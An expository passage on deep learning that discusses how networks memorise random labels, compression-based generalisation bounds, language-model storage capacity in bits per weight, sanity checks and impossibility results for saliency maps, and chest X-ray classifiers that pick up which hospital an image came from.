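and so on, with one more term each time. Each equation contains just one weight that the earlier equations have not already fixed, multiplied by a positive number xⱼ − bⱼ. We can therefore solve them in order, whatever the labels are, which proves the theorem.

Suppose the projections are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. (Two thresholds coincide with the previous projection, which is harmless because ReLU(0) = 0.) The equations are

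w₁ = 1,

2w₁ + w₂ = 0,

3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 1,

and they give output weights of 1, −2 and 2. If the labels were 0, 1 and 0 instead, the same thresholds would work with weights of 0, 1 and −2. The fit says nothing about other inputs. In the first network, a point with projection 4 gets an output of 2, and one with projection 10 gets 8, although every label it was built to fit is 0 or 1.

The team's cropped CIFAR-10 images have 28 × 28 pixels and three colours, so d is 2,352. For 50,000 images, the theorem's construction uses 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The construction needs 50,000 neurons in its hidden layer, but a second one spreads them over k layers, each roughly n/k wide. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments showed that gradient descent finds such weights.

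### Simple patterns come first

A network that can memorise its training set might still learn a rule when the data contain one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. In one test they trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 different starting points, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If a network memorises examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn. This was true of noise inputs, where error rates varied no more than chance would produce. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if some examples fit a common pattern and others do not.

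Their most informative experiment mixed real and random labels, with 20% to 80% of the training data altered. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Meanwhile, the learned function became more complex. For a growing number of images, the team could find changes too small for a person to notice that made the network put the image in a different class.

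Arpit and colleagues also varied the strength of several regularisers. Dropout worked best. At suitable strengths, it limited accuracy on random labels with little effect on accuracy on real images. This qualifies the earlier finding about regularisation, which came mainly from experiments with default settings.

These networks were small and were trained on two simple image collections. A simple pattern may also be the wrong one. The snow behind the huskies is simple, for example, and a network may well learn it early.

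### What random labels still teach

Random labels are unrelated to the images, but the images still have regularities of their own. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks learn these regularities. In their opening example, they trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different images. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can by itself speed up later learning, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round. The network still learned the new images faster than one starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

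The benefit came largely from the early layers. Small patches of photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and statisticians call the main directions principal components. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for idealised, normally distributed inputs, training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions, on average over many runs. They measured the same alignment on real images. When they drew the first layer's weights at random from a distribution with this alignment, a small network got almost all of the gain in speed.

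The same procedure slowed later training when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were changed. The later layers became so specialised that many of their neurons stopped responding to the new images. In both cases, the final test accuracy on true labels was lower than without the random-label stage. The early layers of a network trained on random labels can contain real information about images, so such a network is only a partial randomised control, for heat maps or anything else.

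However, such networks make very different predictions from one another on new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. With true labels, the networks made similar predictions on new images. With random labels, they eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. For a given new image, the predicted class was equally likely to be any of the ten, depending on the starting weights. Gu and Tresp (2019) had made a similar comparison in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, which they summarized as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize".

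Even so, the memorised examples are not entirely independent. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy as the training set grew. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes followed the formula a + b/n for n images. The constant a was about 35 for random labels and about 10 for true labels, and b was about 75,000 for both. By this formula, a network needs about 59 passes to memorise 3,125 random labels but only about 36 to memorise 50,000. The number also fell for random-pixel images, so shared features of photographs cannot be the whole reason. Attri and Guth do not know the mechanism.

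Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger sets of noise took more passes to fit. They used fully connected networks, while Attri and Guth used convolutional ones. In the newer study, the advantage for large sets of random-pixel images also disappeared when the batch size and learning rate grew with the data. The direction of the effect probably depends on such settings.

### Choosing among functions that all fit

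Many functions fit any given training set perfectly, so the training error cannot determine which one a network learns. In a linear model, we can see exactly how the training procedure determines this. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). For a new input of (1, 0), these three predict 5, 3 and 1. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ is always twice w₁, and training ends at (1, 2). Of all the exact fits, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

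Zhang and colleagues showed that the same holds for linear models with any number of examples, as long as there are at least as many weights as examples and the weights start at zero. They also applied the idea to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a kernel method, which is a linear model built on similarities between images. The exact fit with the smallest norm had a test error of only 1.2%, with no regularisation. Filtering the images first to pick out edges and textures halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. A small norm is therefore a poor predictor of which model generalises better, and they called it only a very small piece of the explanation.

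Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, propose that a training algorithm's bias determines which of the many models that fit the data it produces. In the cases they analyse, the resulting function is the sum of a smooth part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise in the training points and does little harm to predictions elsewhere. That would explain how a network can fit some wrong labels and still predict well.

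Networks may not need gradient descent to generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew whole sets of weights at random until one fit the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If so, much of the tendency to generalise must come from the architecture. Wilson suggests that, among the weight settings that fit real data, those that generalise fill far more of the space than those that do not, and that their share grows as networks get larger.

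### Is any of this peculiar to deep networks?

Wilson's main claim is that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because much simpler models behave the same way. One example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that multiplies the square of the j-th coefficient by γʲ, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on higher powers, so the polynomial uses them only when the data require it. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also fit every point in pure noise. The degree-five polynomial in Hanada's example went wrong because it had no penalty on high powers. Wilson also repeats the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more of them are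 altered.

Wilson calls this combination a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything but prefers some solutions to others. Classical bounds penalise it for everything it could represent. Other bounds, also decades old, depend on the particular function that training finds. In a simplified form,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network once the architecture is known. Anyone can get an upper limit on K by compressing the network and measuring the size of the file.

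This bound does distinguish real labels from random ones. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, if a network fits the true labels and compresses to 5,000 bits, the square root is about 0.19, so its true error is probably at most 19 percentage points above its training error. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 such choices needs about 166,000 bits. The square root is then about 1.07, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson reports that an actual calculation of this type, for a network with millions of weights, limited the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

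Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that learners seem to prefer simple functions, but argue that this does not yet explain why they generalise. The classical theorems apply to classes of functions, and show that if a class has low capacity, the gap between training and test error is small whatever the data are like. The newer explanations call a single function simple, for example because it has a small norm or a short description. That kind of simplicity depends on how functions are encoded, since a different encoding can make a short description long. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links it to generalisation without some further assumption about the data. In their view, the name "Occam's razor", the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation, hides that assumption.

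Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss compression bounds like Wilson's in a footnote. Such a bound is informative only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language. The functions that fit CIFAR-10 are compressible, but the bound does not explain why. The reason might lie in the world or in the way people collect and label data, and it might differ between fields. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work suggesting that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

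Wilson is right that fitting noise is not special to deep networks, and that some generalisation bounds still hold despite the random-label experiment. After training, we can check that a network is compressible and has fitted its data, and conclude that it will probably generalise to similar data. But the claim that nothing mysterious remains is too strong, because we still lack a good explanation of why compressible networks can fit the data in so many real tasks.

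### How much a language model can memorise

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, because they have billions of weights and sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, directly measured how much such models can store. They trained small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. A trained model that assigns a string the probability p can be used to encode it in −log₂ p bits. The difference between 704 and this number is the amount of information, in bits, that the model has stored about the string.

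As the team added more strings, the total amount of information each model stored rose and then levelled off. The maximum was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 bits per weight when the models used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when they used 32-bit numbers, so doubling the space for each weight increased the amount stored by less than a tenth. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

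Later measurements of the same kind agree fairly well. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained 3.95 bits per weight when they retrained all of a small model. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. Short training runs gave figures up to a third lower than long ones, so all these figures are best read as lower limits.

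The result also depends on what the model has to store and how often the model sees each item. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which transformers stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per weight for small transformers that had to memorise random answers to arithmetic questions.

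At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could not have memorised more than a small part of it. It may still have memorised particular passages, but a model that completes a training passage correctly has not necessarily memorised it. In the team's experiments on real text with duplicates removed, models trained on enough data completed passages from outside the training set almost as often as passages from within it.

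Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, and only then began to generalise. They suggest this may be because a model without room for separate examples has to store what the examples share. Song and Ye's results show that models don't always have to run out of capacity before they generalise. They trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set but generalised without memorising it first.

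Song and Ye explain this by comparing speeds. For each model size they measured how long it took to learn the division rule, and how long it took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. The second time depended on f, the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill, and was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data. When the answers would fill half the capacity, memorising took about 3,100 passes, and when they would fill a tenth, it took about 37. In a small model, the rule was quicker to learn. In larger models memorising became quicker, and beyond roughly that size they showed grokking, memorising first and generalising later. The match was approximate, and the evidence comes from one arithmetic task. It does suggest that what a network learns depends on which solution training reaches first as well as on what the network has room for.

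### What a perfect fit is worth

A perfect score on the training data is no evidence that a network has learned a real rule, because the same network can score perfectly when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. Memorisation can also mislead anyone trying to explain the network's answers. If a network has memorised the label "frog" for a photograph of a ship, it answers "frog" because that photograph had that label in training. An explanation based on frog-like features would be wrong, however convincing it looked.

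A network's ability to fit random labels does not show that a network trained on real labels has merely memorised them. Small Inception classified about 86% of new images correctly when trained on real labels, against 10% when trained on random ones, and memorised labels alone cannot explain the difference. They also cannot explain why separately trained networks agree about images that none of them has seen. Equally accurate networks can still behave differently in use, however. Held-out data can show that a network has learned some regularity, but that regularity may be a misleading one, such as snow in the background of the images.

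## Heat maps of a network whose weights have been scrambled

A heat map of the attribution scores for an image's pixels can help show whether a classifier relies on the snow behind a husky. Such maps are hard to verify because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain published a check that does not need one. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before, although the networks no longer contained anything they had learned.

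### When either input is enough

Crediting inputs is hard even for a function with a single ReLU:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

For inputs of 0 and 1, this function computes "or". Its value is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero for both inputs because the ReLU is off and a tiny change in either input leaves it off. Removing one input, by setting it to 0, also leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1. Both methods give each input a score of zero. But removing both inputs would lower the output from 1 to 0, so they can't both be irrelevant.

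Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. It needs a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of whatever the network is looking at. For photographs this is usually a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

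IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In a linear model the average gradient is the weight, so in the rent example the extra 30 square metres get a score of 12 × 30 = 360, as before.

For the "or" function with a baseline of (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), where f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½ and each input scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the output's rise from 0 to 1.

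With a baseline of (1, 0) instead, x₁ does not change along the line, so it scores zero. The input x₂ rises from 0 to 1, but the output stays at 1, so x₂ also scores zero. Both sets of scores are correct. The first explains why the output differs from its value with neither input, and the second explains why it is the same as with x₁ alone. Someone who sees only the finished heat map cannot tell which baseline it uses.

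Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, as in the "exclusive or" example, and it gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

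"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" chose integrated gradients by listing properties that a good method should have, because the researchers did not trust experiments to decide. If blacking out the highlighted pixels lowers the network's score, the heat map may be right, or the network may be reacting to an image unlike any it saw in training. The researchers could find no empirical test that separated faults in the altered images, the model and the attribution method.

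### Scrambling the weights

The Google Brain test avoids part of this problem by altering the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and to a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They scrambled Inception's weights in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and redrew the map for the same image after each step. They also scrambled one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

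The team used several measures of how much a map had changed. Spearman rank correlation compares how the two maps rank the pixels by score. The team calculated it with and without the signs of the scores, since a pixel can count for or against a class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in them.

The second test altered the labels. The team trained each of the smaller networks once on the true labels and once on permuted ones, until it got more than 95% of its training examples right. Zhang and colleagues had shown that such networks can do this even with permuted labels. The team then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. They argue that if a method's maps of CT scans stay the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the maps evidently explained nothing about how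 scans relate to diagnoses.

| Method | What it computes | Map after scrambling the weights | Map after training on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change in each pixel | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Does not change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |
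| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The gradient, or its average, times the pixel's value (for a black baseline) | Keeps its outline, but the signs change | Keeps its outline, but the signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation fails. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also fails. Integrated gradients is harder to classify. After several blocks of Inception had been scrambled, its map still showed the outline of a bird, and its rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

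The label test is less clear-cut than the weight test. A network trained on random labels is only a partial control, so a sound method might well give partly similar maps for it and for the network trained on true labels. A network whose weights have been completely scrambled shares only its architecture with the original.

### How a map turns into an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no training data and no network, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked very similar to some of the heat maps, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

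They traced the resemblance to the convolutional structure, using a one-layer network that applies a single small filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to nearby ReLUs that are on. In an area of even brightness, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some ReLUs switch state, so the gradient can vary from pixel to pixel.

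A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Take a row of pixels with brightness

… 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 …

and a filter that computes −2 × left neighbour + 1 × pixel + 0.8 × right neighbour. Where the brightness is even at 1, the result is −0.2, and where it is even at 2, the result is −0.4, so the ReLUs there are off. At the last 1 the result is −2 + 1 + 1.6 = 0.6, and at the first 2 it is −2 + 2 + 1.6 = 1.6. Only these two ReLUs are on. The gradients for the six pixels are

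0, −2, −1, 1.8, 0.8, 0,

so the map is blank except around the edge. The filter weights are arbitrary, and nothing has been learned. Another filter would give different numbers, but it would still treat all the pixels in an even area alike.

This explains the edges in a one-layer network's map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. They cite a more direct explanation for guided backpropagation. A theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues found that the method partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even when the weights are random.

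Methods that multiply the gradient by the input retain the image for a simpler reason. If you multiply a picture of a white digit on a black background by random numbers, the background stays black and the digit stays visible. In each case, a person who expects a classifier to look at the bird or the digit sees it outlined in the map and takes that as confirmation.

### Signs and black pixels

The results for integrated gradients depend heavily on how one compares the maps. Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018) had objected to a workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the analysis on MNIST and found two causes for the similarity.

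Black pixels are one reason two heat maps can have a high rank correlation even if the rest of their scores are random. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, whatever the network computes, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros raise the correlation, which is already above 0.8 when they make up half the entries.

The other was the use of absolute values. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero as the network was randomised. When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the signs but counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell sharply and levelled off at about 0.4. They calculated that multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers would give an expected correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

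Adebayo and colleagues took up these objections in their later paper, which is why they report correlations both with and without signs. The exchange shows that integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but not that a person can see the difference. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. They also stress that they had shown only that this evidence against such methods was weak, not that the methods were trustworthy.

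### Is the test itself sound?

Later critics also questioned the conclusions about guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the test's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map and a correct map of a trained network may both highlight the digit. The two maps would then agree even if the method had no fault.

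Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test on these tasks. In the espresso example, its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did equally well, and they see no reason in such tests to prefer either method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failed test may reflect a particular combination of network, method and task rather than a general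 insensitivity to the weights.

The main evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It does not show that the method's maps of ordinary photographs are informative. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, it gives us no evidence about what the trained network does, even if it highlights the right object.

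Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection, about passing the test. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps consist of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as the best possible result. A program that drew random dots would beat every real method. Binder and colleagues think this is partly why the gradient does so well, since gradients in deep ReLU networks come to resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues had found.

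Their other argument is that scrambling from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay important. They prove that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights in the next layer have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution. In networks with residual connections, much of the signal bypasses a scrambled layer. When they scrambled single layers of a 34-layer residual network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should have remained similar too.

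These points are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling the weights has any effect. But they don't account for guided backpropagation's failure in the 2018 test, where its maps had not changed even at the last step, when no trained weights remained in the network.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's prediction fell. They report that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the team had helped to invent, did better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients. That is some evidence for these methods, but blurring the sharpest edges in a photograph probably disturbs most classifiers, so an ordinary edge detector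 might do well too.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their first version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that improves a method's result under SSIM. The gradient methods then looked worse, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise apparently explains a small part of the original differences.

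Their second version scrambles the whole network and does not compare maps directly. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, with a proportion pᵢ in bin i, and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. A scrambled network's output is close to random, so its map should have a higher entropy than the original map. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and data set, no method was consistently best. None reached the entropy of a purely random map, even when the whole network was random, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them perform poorly in absolute terms.

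Newer architectures may do better. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT, an image transformer designed so that its decisions can be traced to patches of the image. When the researchers scrambled the weights in its layers, starting from the output, the maps changed greatly. They took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions, but the test can't show that, because a map can change completely and still be wrong. HiT was also built to be interpretable, so the result is little evidence about ordinary transformers, and heat maps over pixels don't apply to language models.

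*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists heat maps among several kinds of explanation that can look plausible for a random network. It proposes comparison with a randomised network as a routine control, including for methods that read internal activations. It also cites work in which researchers altered images to change the heat map arbitrarily without changing the network's output. A heat map can therefore pass the scrambling test and still not establish what the network does.

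### Three models with the same attribution

Scrambling tests detect methods whose results don't depend on the network's weights. But a method can depend on every weight and still be unable to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large family of methods, those that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can now be a collection of examples. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley method, have both properties.

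The questions they have in mind are about changes near the actual input. Would a higher income improve this applicant's chance of a loan? Does the output depend on the watermark in the corner of an X-ray? Take three possible models of a lender's score, with x for income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 1:

A(x) = x,

B(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

C(x) = 2x − 2 ReLU(x − ½).

Models A, B and C all output 0 at the baseline income of 0 and 1 at the applicant's income of 1. Income is the only feature, so completeness requires its score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in all three models. But near an income of 1, the output of A rises with income, the output of B falls and the output of C stays flat. An applicant who took the positive score as advice to earn more would therefore benefit under A, do worse under B and gain nothing under C.

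The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near the input, for example rising or falling, and decides by any rule that looks only at the attribution. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right over all the models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

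Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

The result requires two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary beyond the neighbourhood in question, and some of the baseline must lie outside it. Typical baselines, such as a black image or the training data, meet this condition. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as B and C are. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

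To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the function's behaviour near the input, then tilt the function outside that neighbourhood until its average over the baseline produces whatever score they want. Because the method is linear, other features do not interfere, so they can always build two models with opposite behaviours and the same attribution, like A and B. The rule receives the same numbers for both models, so it outputs "falling" with the same probability p for each. It is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1.

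This result concerns worst cases, which networks trained on real data might avoid, but Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is more common. For simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitably chosen, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and checked the attributions against what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment.

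The plain gradient and two other local methods, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tables of data. On images, every method performed close to chance. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a severe test. People generally use heat maps to find regions, and a map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still show that the network relies on the snow. The theorem also extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not establish how often heat maps of real networks are misleading about such groups.

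According to a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. For example, a rent model might receive the floor area in both square metres and square feet, and two equally accurate versions of the model could each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking would have to change between versions, while a stable one would have to misdescribe one version or leave the two features tied, making it incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified the core proof, which takes four lines.

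### Questions that can still be answered

Some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered reliably. In a linear model, all of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues studied give the right answer. In any smooth model, the gradient reliably shows the effect of a tiny change in one feature, because that is what it measures by definition. For larger changes, the surest method is to make the change and run the model again.

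Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Assume that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The user wants to distinguish a feature that has no effect within a range δ from one that changes the output by at least ε somewhere in that range, and tries n random values. If the feature has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If it has one, their formula for the probability of finding it is

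1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a probability above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs. A computer can do that many, but it could not do enough to cover every pixel of a photograph.

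Such queries can show how inputs act together, which a heat map can't do because it gives each input a single score. For example, running the "or" function on all four combinations of 0 and 1 shows that when both inputs are 1, removing either one has no effect but removing both does. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion combinations, so a user has to decide in advance which ones matter. For the husky, the natural test is to replace the snow with grass and see whether the label changes, although the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data.

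## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Held-out images usually contain the same spurious patterns as the training images, but images from other hospitals may not. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested chest X-ray networks on both kinds of image. They found that a network could raise its score by identifying the hospital an image came from.

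### Three hospital systems

The team collected 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks.

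The table lists each network's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image higher than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
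| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate drop. The network trained on both hospitals had the best score in Indiana, so the extra data may well have helped. But that score was 0.815, far below its 0.931 on the usual kind of test.

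The 0.931 is also odd because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when the team tested each set separately.

### How a disease rate becomes a cue

The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, which is 14,515 out of 15,868, or 91.5%. Let b be the share of the other images that come from Mount Sinai, which is 27,881 out of 138,648, or 20.1%. The program ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both images are from the same hospital, it has a tie, which counts as half. So

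AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b) ≈ 0.857.

Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861, without looking at a single lung.

A network can do better by combining the hospital with what the image shows. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. At Mount Sinai the odds rise from 0.52 to 2.08, a probability of about 68%, while at NIH they rise from 0.012 to 0.049, a probability below 5%. A network that minimises its error on the pooled images should therefore score the same shadow very differently at the two hospitals. This is statistically sound as long as every new image comes from one of them.

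The cue is useful only if the network can tell the hospitals apart. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

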